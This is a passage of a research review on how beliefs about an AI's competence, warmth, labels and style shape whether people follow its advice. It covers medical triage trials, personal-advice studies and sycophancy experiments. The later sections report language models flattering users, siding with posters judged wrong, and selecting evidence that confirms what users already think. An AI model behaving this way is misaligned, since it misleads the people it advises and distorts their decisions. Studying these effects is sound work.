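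The confidence ratings are better evidence of belief. With money at stake, people who could use the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they had entered answers just to fill in a box, they would have had little reason to claim to be so sure. Their confidence lost them money, and the averages imply a loss of about 6 cents per question with the AI, compared with about 1 cent without it.

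People are also much less likely to adopt a ready answer when they already have one of their own. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, fewer than one in five students without feedback gave up a confident, correct answer in response to a one-line message. The film questions, by contrast, were so obscure that most people had little knowledge to weigh against the AI's answer. They probably found it appealing partly because it was convenient and partly because they assumed that AI generally knows such things.

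Marcoccia and colleagues do not settle on one explanation. They suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit, or that fluent wording may stop people from noticing their own doubts. To separate trust from the other two, researchers could show everyone the same wrong answers but describe the model as highly accurate to some and unreliable to others. If the description made no difference, the availability of an answer or its fluent wording would be the better explanation.

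### The missing test

No experiment described here both varies what people are told about an AI's competence and gives them harmful advice in an open conversation. Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's track record, which people had to learn from feedback. Yin and colleagues varied the AI's stated accuracy, but the advice was a single prediction. Greubel and colleagues used conversations and harmful recommendations, but varied the chatbot's owner rather than its stated ability.

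Jones and colleagues write that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments varied observed accuracy, which leaves stated accuracy untested. An experiment to test it would describe the same chatbot as highly capable to some people and as error-prone to others, and separately assign each person good or harmful advice. The descriptions would leave out the chatbot's motives and owner, so that any effect came from perceived competence. The researchers would record what each person planned to do before the conversation and what they did afterwards.

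In open conversation, people may write differently to a chatbot they think is expert and so receive different advice. Greubel and colleagues suggest keeping the advice the same while changing its supposed source. Running both open-conversation and fixed-advice studies would help separate the effect of believing the advice from the effect of having a different conversation. Including good advice as well as harmful advice would show whether a claim of competence makes people more willing to accept any advice or worse at telling good advice from harmful advice.

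## Does the same happen with medical and personal advice?

Mistakes in medical and personal advice can do far more harm than mistakes about speed dating, film trivia or invented funds, and many people now ask AI for such advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health provider.

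Two sets of experiments on medical advice seem to contradict each other. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that people trusted advice less if they thought an AI had helped write it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as answers from doctors.

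### The same advice with different labels

Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people four short exchanges in which patients asked about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited and checked. The researchers told some people that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI chatbot, and the rest that the two had written them together.

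People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second of two studies, 1,230 UK adults also rated how willing they would be to follow it. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower in the two AI groups than in the doctor group. That is a modest gap, since a random person from the doctor group would be more willing than a random person from the AI group about 59% of the time. Telling people that a doctor had worked with the AI did not help.

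At the end, people could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. In the doctor group 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the group told about both. These differences could be due to chance, so the label had no clear effect. Saving a link is very different from taking a medicine, but it was the only behavior the study measured.

### Different answers with no label

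Shekar and colleagues took 150 medical questions that people had posted on HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged 56% of the AI answers accurate and 44% inaccurate. In one experiment, 96 people imagined being the patient and rated ten answers each, without knowing who had written them.

| Rating with the source hidden | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
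|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Likely to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers. The differences between inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers could be due to chance, as could all the differences in how likely people were to follow the advice.

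These results are compatible with those of Reis and colleagues, who kept the answer the same and changed its label, whereas Shekar and colleagues removed the label and compared different answers. In a separate test, people identified an answer's source correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, so general distrust of AI could hardly have lowered their ratings of the AI answers.

The doctors' answers were also harder to understand. Some were terse and full of typos, and people rated their understanding of them at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for the AI answers. Some of the apparent trust in AI may therefore be a preference for clear writing. People trusted the accurate AI answers about 0.4 standard deviations more than the doctors' answers, calculated from the reported averages. In the study by Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations.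 The two studies used different scales, but the comparison suggests that a clear AI answer could lose some trust because of its label and still do as well as a doctor's hurried reply.

In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues showed 100 people AI answers with a randomly chosen label for their source. People trusted accurate answers more when they thought the answers came from a doctor, but the label made no clear difference to their trust in inaccurate ones. This would be good news if it held up, because a respected source would add more trust to right advice than to wrong advice. But only about 33 people saw each label, and each rated only about three answers of each kind. The label also had little effect on how likely people were to follow the advice.

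It is unclear how bad the inaccurate answers were. The doctors who judged these answers knew an AI had written them. When six other doctors rated AI and human answers without knowing the source, they found no reliable difference in accuracy. An answer could also count as inaccurate because most judges had marked it "maybe" rather than "no". Some of these answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' own.

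Mental health professionals may show a similar preference for human advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians could not tell whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. The belief may not have caused the higher ratings, though, because clinicians may have guessed that an expert wrote the answers they already liked.

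All these people were judging someone else's problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites evidence that patients "act on LLM-generated medical advice regardless of its quality", but ratings from people who imagine being patients cannot establish that real patients do this.

### Advice that sounds right

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) varied both the advice and its supposed source. They told 1,502 US adults that health advice came from a human nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The cases each person read included someone trying to lower their cholesterol and someone with chest discomfort.

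The source of the advice changed people's view of the adviser's competence more than their view of whether the patient should follow it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6, the AI nurse's at 4.82 and ChatGPT's at 4.88. When they rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4, the averages were 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The gap between the human and AI nurses was 13% of the competence scale's range but only 5% of the advice scale's.

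Calling the AI a nurse and describing its medical training did not make it seem more competent than ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow an AI's advice more if they thought it was a specialist. The description may have been too weak, or people may already have thought ChatGPT knew a lot about medicine.

The content of the advice mattered more than its source. Some people read advice that most would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going to hospital with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was also accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, or treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. With all three sources, people were less inclined to say the patient should follow the surprising advice, by 0.16 points in the cholesterol case and 0.41 in the chest case.

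If people check advice against their expectations, they may accept a wrong answer that sounds right, no matter who gives it, and reject a right answer that sounds odd. In the warfarin example, many people think of ibuprofen as a harmless household drug, so the chatbot's mistake would fit what they already believe. The chest case is weaker evidence for this, because going to hospital was also the safer choice, and people who preferred it may have been cautious.

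Landrum and colleagues also measured scepticism towards medicine, using statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more with these statements tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18. The researchers found no such link for ChatGPT. If the result holds outside the experiment, a medical AI may appeal most to people who are reluctant to check its answers with a doctor.

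### What people say they did weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most widely used models. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution, and later asked whether they had acted on it.

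Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. In an analysis of 1,698 people by topic, 73.0% of those who discussed health and 64.8% of those who discussed careers followed the advice.

These figures show that people often act on AI advice, but not how much the AI changed what they did. Someone who asks how to sleep better and is told to put their phone away may have already planned to. Comparing with the control group doesn't resolve this, because its chatbot also gave suggestions, and on different topics. The trial also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes to please the researchers.

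Luettgau and colleagues had an AI rate how much was at stake in each conversation, based on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main suggestion was. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the stakes were high or very high, as did 62% of those who described their problem as very severe. The researchers conclude that people do not rely less on AI when more is at stake.

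People who follow advice about serious problems are not necessarily being careless. They have more reason to act, and the advice may be to see a doctor. The danger would be clearer if people followed harmful high-stakes advice as readily as good advice, but the trial could not test this because the researchers filtered out harmful messages.

A second AI model checked every reply before participants saw it, and the chatbot rewrote any that the checker flagged. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. At that rate, about 9,600 people in a million would see a potentially harmful reply in a 20-minute conversation. The true rate could be higher, because the review did not cover harmful replies that the filter missed. Harm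 was also hard to define, and the professionals who rated examples to train the filter showed only slight to fair agreement.

The benefits of the advice were small too. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, and about the same two to three weeks later. Those who said they followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. In the simple model of harm, even rare harmful answers could outweigh a small average gain from good advice. But the trial measured only general well-being, so it could have missed practical benefits such as a better job application.

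### Why people can distrust AI and still follow it

Luettgau and colleagues report no sign of "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. But nobody in the trial received advice from a person, so it could not have detected a preference for human advisers. People may follow three-quarters of an AI's suggestions and still be more willing to follow a doctor's.

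People may also feel differently about their own problems than about a stranger's. In the study by Reis and colleagues, people judged a written answer to someone else's question. In the trial, participants chose the subject, explained their situation and could object to suggestions they didn't like, so the advice they ended up with may have suited them better.

In the trial, people who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not reliably predict this. People were slightly more likely to act on surprising advice, whereas Landrum and colleagues found that people thought less of counterintuitive advice. People may welcome a fresh idea about a difficult friendship more than a strange claim about chest pain.

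The trial provides little direct evidence about perceived competence. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people see modern chatbots as experienced and credible, but they did not vary that belief. More experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, perhaps because they thought more highly of AI or were better at getting useful answers from it.

In an earlier survey, people seemed to follow health advice from AI chatbots less often than information from search engines or health websites. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 people where they looked for health information. Of the 63 who used AI chatbots, 30 said they had followed the advice and only 12 had checked it against another source. People also checked chatbot advice less often than information from search engines or health websites.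 Low trust might explain why they followed it less, but not why they checked it less. Perhaps many were only curious and had no decision to make.

People with more favourable attitudes to medical AI were more likely to use chatbots for health information, with a correlation of 0.31. This fits the idea that belief in an AI's ability affects how often people ask it for advice, though using a chatbot may also improve their attitudes to it.

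### Does personalised advice have more influence?

Chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations or use personal details people have given them. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, some people talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their demographic details and their answers to questionnaires about their problem. Of these, 77.7% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot had no such information. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the personal information probably caused the difference. It may have made the advice more useful rather than making the chatbot seem more expert.

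*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation over a longer period. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of their previous conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for a third, it received no information about them.

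After the first conversation, both groups with a personalised chatbot reported following less of its advice than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers note that it did have extra instructions for personalising its replies, which may have made the advice less appealing.

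People rated the chatbot as more competent with each session and reported following more of its advice, whether or not it was personalised. Repeated use may therefore increase perceived competence even when nobody makes new claims about the system. But the two ratings could have risen together without one causing the other. Every group also used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions each day.

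On the last day, the researchers tested overreliance by asking people to think of new uses for a household object, with a possible bonus for plausible ideas. An AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The result is mildly reassuring, but spotting an impossible use for a household object is much easier than spotting bad advice about a marriage.

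Regular use may also affect where else people go for help. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those who used the memory-based or the non-personalised chatbot had also become less comfortable asking other people. If this led them to consult others less in real life, other people would have fewer chances to correct the AI's mistakes.

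### When the conversation goes wrong

Bad outcomes can have causes other than believing an AI too much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

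When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

Much of the models' knowledge went unused in conversations with people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added to it later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who told the chatbot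 about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not exactly where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

More of the knowledge was lost between the conversation and the final answer. Judging by the percentages, people passed on a relevant condition in at most about half of the cases where the model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7% correct, so they had little ability to pick out the right suggestions.

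People in this study would often have done better by following the AI more closely, since the models alone were better at choosing the right care. But following it could also have been dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The AI correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The conversation caused this bad advice, but it would have done harm only if the person believed it, in which case they might have died.

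Belief may also affect what people tell the AI. Doctors usually ask for the details they need. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's account, matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of doctor may expect it to ask questions too, and may assume that nothing else matters if it doesn't. Bean and colleagues did not test this, but they found one person who held back information to check the AI's suggestions, and two who seemed to judge it as they would a human, one of whom noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

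### Do newer models solve the problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers respond that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Improvements in how models ask questions and explain their answers may matter more than better medical knowledge, which was not what people in the experiment lacked most.

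Google has tested a chatbot designed to ask questions. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can draw out what patients know, but the study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and relied on doctors to catch any mistakes.

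Newer models still make some dangerous mistakes even without a user to confuse them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A patient who trusted one of these answers might delay urgent treatment.

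Trials with medical students suggest that the task and the user's knowledge also matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI help diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a small trial of simulated emergencies, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, AI help made decisions neither faster nor more accurate. Teams with AI often deferred to it, and in 3 of 18 scenarios every team with AI chose a wrong answer. Poorly worded questions may have contributed, so deference was probably not the only problem.

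### Too little belief can also cost health

Rejecting an AI's advice can do harm if that advice is better than the alternative. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases when it had the full descriptions. The people in the experiment chose it in about 43% of cases, with or without an AI model to help them.

In 100 cases like those, someone who rejected GPT-4o's answers and did as well as the average participant would choose the right care about 22 fewer times than someone who followed them. Some people might reject such answers. In the experiment by Reis and colleagues, participants were less willing to follow good advice when they thought an AI had helped produce it.

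The same distrust can affect doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with 1,276 adults, who rated doctors as less competent if their profiles mentioned using AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16 if the doctor used AI for diagnosis. A patient who avoids such a doctor may miss a better diagnosis without seeing the AI's advice.

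GPT-4o still chose the wrong level of care in about a third of cases, even with a full description written by doctors, so these figures don't show that people should trust whatever a chatbot tells them at home. The case for more trust is strongest when the AI has full information about the patient, and much weaker when it has only a few sentences from a worried person, which is often all it gets at home.

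### What cases of real injury can show

Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile allegations that conversations with AI contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes and suicide. Such cases matter even if they are rare, and a single 20-minute conversation with a filtered chatbot can't rule them out. But harm that follows a conversation with an AI does not by itself show that the person thought the AI was competent, or that this belief made the outcome worse.

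To test that explanation, investigators would need the full conversation, a record of what the person thought the AI could do, and evidence of what they would have done without it. A person in crisis might keep talking to a chatbot because they feel close to it or have nobody else, even if they don't see it as an expert. Their illness might also have affected how much they used the AI and what happened to them.

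Research on self-diagnosis has a similar gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the kind of incomplete questions patients ask. Expert and non-expert judges both rated only 31% of its 94 answers as correct. The test shows that patients could easily receive bad advice but did not measure whether anyone believed the answers, delayed treatment or came to harm.

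## Does a human-like or expert manner make bad advice more influential?

People judge a chatbot by how it talks as well as by what they have heard about it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. Four features of its manner might make the patient more likely to believe it:

| Cue | Example | Belief it should mainly strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | The chatbot has a name and a voice, and says "I" | It means well |
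| Warmth | It says it is sorry about the headache | It means well |
| Expert style | It reasons in an orderly way from general principles | It is able |
| Expert label | The screen calls it a pharmacist | It has authority, and is able |

Designers and experimenters often combine human-like and expert cues, but people's ratings suggest that the two affect different beliefs. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 conversations with language models. People trusted a model more and found it more useful if they saw it as warm or competent. Those who saw a model as warm also tended to see it as human-like, but perceived competence did not predict human likeness.

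### Names, voices and "I"

Most of the evidence on human likeness concerns how people rate a model or its answers. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues, among others, as evidence that a model's answers seem more credible and less risky when they use "I" and emotional language. This doesn't show that people follow more of the model's wrong answers.

Human-like cues can also raise expectations, so that a single failure makes people angrier, according to *Humanizing Machines*. But Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people were more forgiving of errors by a more human-like chatbot. They also cite research in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies, when they read it as a conversation rather than as static text. The research on conversation is closer to a test of harm, but conversation differs from static text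 in many ways besides seeming human.

### Warmth and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues tested whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. (The right answer is a tigress from Champawat in India; the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.) Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and could check them on the web or with another chatbot. A randomly chosen group saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers with emojis and emotional words added, the greeting "Amazing question!" at the start, and an offer to explore the topic further at the end.

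When the chatbot was warm, the odds of choosing its wrong answer were about twice as high (p = 0.030) and the odds of choosing its right answer were 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). Only the first result was statistically significant, and the paper presents warmth as a cause of overreliance. But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably made people readier to accept any answer rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people followed half of a neutral chatbot's answers, right or wrong, these odds imply that they would follow about two-thirds of a warm one's.

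Some of the extra agreement may have been harmless. When the chatbot was wrong, people who used the warm version did not give clearly fewer correct answers. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked answers, which seemed to be mostly a matter of habit. For every question, 82 people looked something up on ordinary websites, while 63 people never did.

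People's views of the chatbot's ability predicted their agreement with it much better than its warmth did. After each question, people rated how difficult the question was for the chatbot. For each standard deviation increase in rated difficulty, the odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by about 85%, and the odds of accepting a right one fell by nearly 80%. Doubting the chatbot's competence was therefore associated with rejecting both its errors and its good answers. People gave the rating after they had chosen, so the doubt may have formed after the choice.

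The estimated effect of warmth already adjusts for this rating and for people's general trust in chatbots. If warmth worked only by making the chatbot seem more competent, little of the effect should have remained. People may have gone along with a friendly chatbot for some other reason, though two questionnaire measures can't capture everything they believed about its competence.

Other results on warmth are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. They cite another in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots.

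### A polite chatbot that misled people less

A polite manner made bad advice less influential in an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), reported in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Students answered 30 difficult quiz questions and learned after each one whether they were right. A neutral chatbot helped 68 of the students, and a polite one that used phrases such as "with respect" helped the other 52. The researchers had prepared the chatbot's replies in advance, with correct answers for 21 questions and invented ones for nine.

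The paper reports that students chose the invented answer 25% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. For correct answers, the figures were 64% and 62%. These look like follow rates, but they don't fit the quiz scores. Someone who accepted 62% of the correct answers and rejected 80% of the invented ones could get at most 67% of the quiz right, and the polite group averaged 69%. The figures do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions, which is how a note in the paper seems to define them. The follow rates would then be:

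| Calculated from the reported averages | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 21) | 19.2 (91%) | 18.6 (89%) |
| Invented answers accepted (of 9) | 7.5 (83%) | 6.0 (67%) |
| Discrimination | 8 points | 22 points |

On this reading, politeness helped more than the paper suggests, although students still accepted two-thirds of the polite chatbot's invented answers. Pak and colleagues also conclude that politeness made students more discerning and more cautious, but they based that analysis on the published percentages, so it would need recalculating.

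Politeness did not seem to work by changing students' beliefs about the chatbot. They trusted the two versions about equally and rated their expertise similarly. Students with the polite version found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's polite wording made them pay closer attention. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people relied more on automation when it was less polite, perhaps because it made them less confident in themselves.

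The polite wording may also have signalled doubt. In the paper's example, the polite chatbot invents an architect for Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, and ends by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". The neutral version of this answer has no such ending, and neither does the polite version of the correct answer. If other invented answers contained similar hints, students may have reacted to the doubt rather than the politeness.

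Even if politeness did help, this would not contradict the results on warmth. "With respect" is formal and slightly distant, while emojis and "Amazing question!" are enthusiastic. A manner that makes people stop and read may protect them better than one that makes agreement feel pleasant.

### Sounding like an expert and having an expert's label

A financial planner's advice usually comes with both a professional style and a professional title. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated style from title in an experiment with 285 US adults. A second paper, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), has the same authors, sample size and design, so both papers probably describe the same experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

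The researchers took AI-written advice on eight money problems and rewrote it by hand in the style of a certified financial planner and in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts, numbers and recommendation the same. People saw the advice with the correct label, a wrong label or no label.

Without a label, people rated the expert-style advice above the AI-style advice on eight of ten questions, including whether they would trust it and feel comfortable following it. They did not think its source was clearly more knowledgeable, so style mostly affected their opinion of the advice rather than of the adviser. An expert label did make the source seem more knowledgeable, as Kapadia and colleagues report in the second paper.

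The effects were modest. Across all the labels, people were 0.23 standard deviations more willing to follow expert-style advice than AI-style advice. Clearer writing could explain part of this, because people found the expert version easier to read. But they found the forum version at least as easy to read, and they didn't trust it more than the AI version or think its source knew more.

In an exploratory comparison, Kapadia and colleagues found that people rated the quality of AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert label than when it had no label. People also seemed to notice differences in style most when the advice was labeled as AI, so an expert label may make them read less critically. But Landrum and colleagues found that calling a chatbot an "AI nurse" did not make it seem more competent than ChatGPT. A label may improve people's impressions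 more if it attributes the advice to a human expert.

The experiment shows that people prefer the same financial recommendation when it sounds professional. This is a reason for concern, because a language model can write in a professional style whether or not its recommendation is sound. But none of the advice was deliberately wrong, and nobody made a real decision, so the experiment can't show that an expert manner makes bad advice more harmful.

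### Advice that flatters the user

A pleasing manner can also change what the advice says. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

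The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

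| Flattering compared with critical AI | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases after a critical reply and in 50% after a flattering one.

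The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. In the live chats, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). There was no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The critical chatbot may therefore have made people doubt themselves at least as much as the flattering one reassured them. Some users in the live chats may also have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot gave the bad advice.

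The first experiment also tested human likeness and warmth together. Some people read a reply in a friendly, informal tone, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while others read the same content in machine-like prose. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of flattery.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed human as more capable and, by a wider margin, more moral. But the reply did not influence people more when they thought a human had written it.

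### Why did people prefer the flattering AI?

People rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the flattering AI for advice. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like to see themselves as good and that flattery confirms this view without requiring them to change.

The flattery was also easy to miss because it sounded like analysis rather than praise. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, people judged the flattering and critical AIs equally objective. For example, when a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" but said they seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

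People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. They may not think about it while they are asking for help.

### Does flattery work through belief in competence?

People rated the adviser as more capable when they thought it was human, by about half a point on an eight-point scale, but flattery did not clearly influence them more. This counts against perceived competence as the main reason flattery influenced them, though the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter.

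Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which seems to conflict with the earlier evidence. But they rated its objectivity after reading the reply, and someone who accepts a verdict is likely to call it fair. Their belief that the adviser was objective may have been a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which an AI misleads people by selecting evidence that fits what they already think. Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule about numbers. They suspect it is "multiples of 4", but the real rule is "even numbers". If the AI only gives examples that fit their guess, such as 8, 12 and 20, every example is true but the selection is biased. A person who thinks the examples are a fair sample should update as follows:

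odds on own guess after *n* examples = odds before × (1/*q*)ⁿ

Here *q*, the chance that a fair example would fit the guess even if the real rule were "even numbers", is one half. Someone who starts with even odds will reach 8 to 1, or 89% confidence, after three examples. But they have learned nothing, because the AI would have given the same examples whatever the rule was.

The rule in the paper's experiment was also even numbers. Of the people who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among users of an ordinary GPT model. The GPT users still became slightly more confident over three rounds.

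Advice about a quarrel can be one-sided in the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their view. A user who takes such a reply as balanced has good reason to feel more justified in the quarrel. This requires the user to believe that the adviser is fair, but not that it is an expert.

Belief in an AI's competence may matter more over time, because agreeing with people can make an adviser seem more competent. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a novice working on a machine-learning problem ignored a correct warning from a less agreeable chatbot, then rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with them. Lu and Yin similarly found that people without feedback relied more on a model that agreed with opinions they held confidently. A flattering chatbot could therefore persuade someone by confirming what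 they think, and also seem more competent to them, which would make its next answer more persuasive.

Feeling understood may also sway people, whatever the AI says. *Characterizing the spiral* proposes this as one way chatbots may contribute to delusions. The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides some evidence against it, since a friendly reply was no more persuasive than a machine-like one. But participants read only one reply about an imagined conflict, which is very different from months of intimate conversation.

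### What would removing the cues achieve?

Making a chatbot's wording less friendly would probably reduce harm only modestly. The results from Yazan and colleagues suggest that people would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile where mistakes are especially dangerous, as with drug interactions. Less friendly wording would do little about flattery if the chatbot still told users they were right.

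Training a model to be warm can do more damage, because it can make the answers themselves worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on friendlier versions of ordinary replies. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. Versions of three of the models trained to be cold and direct did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

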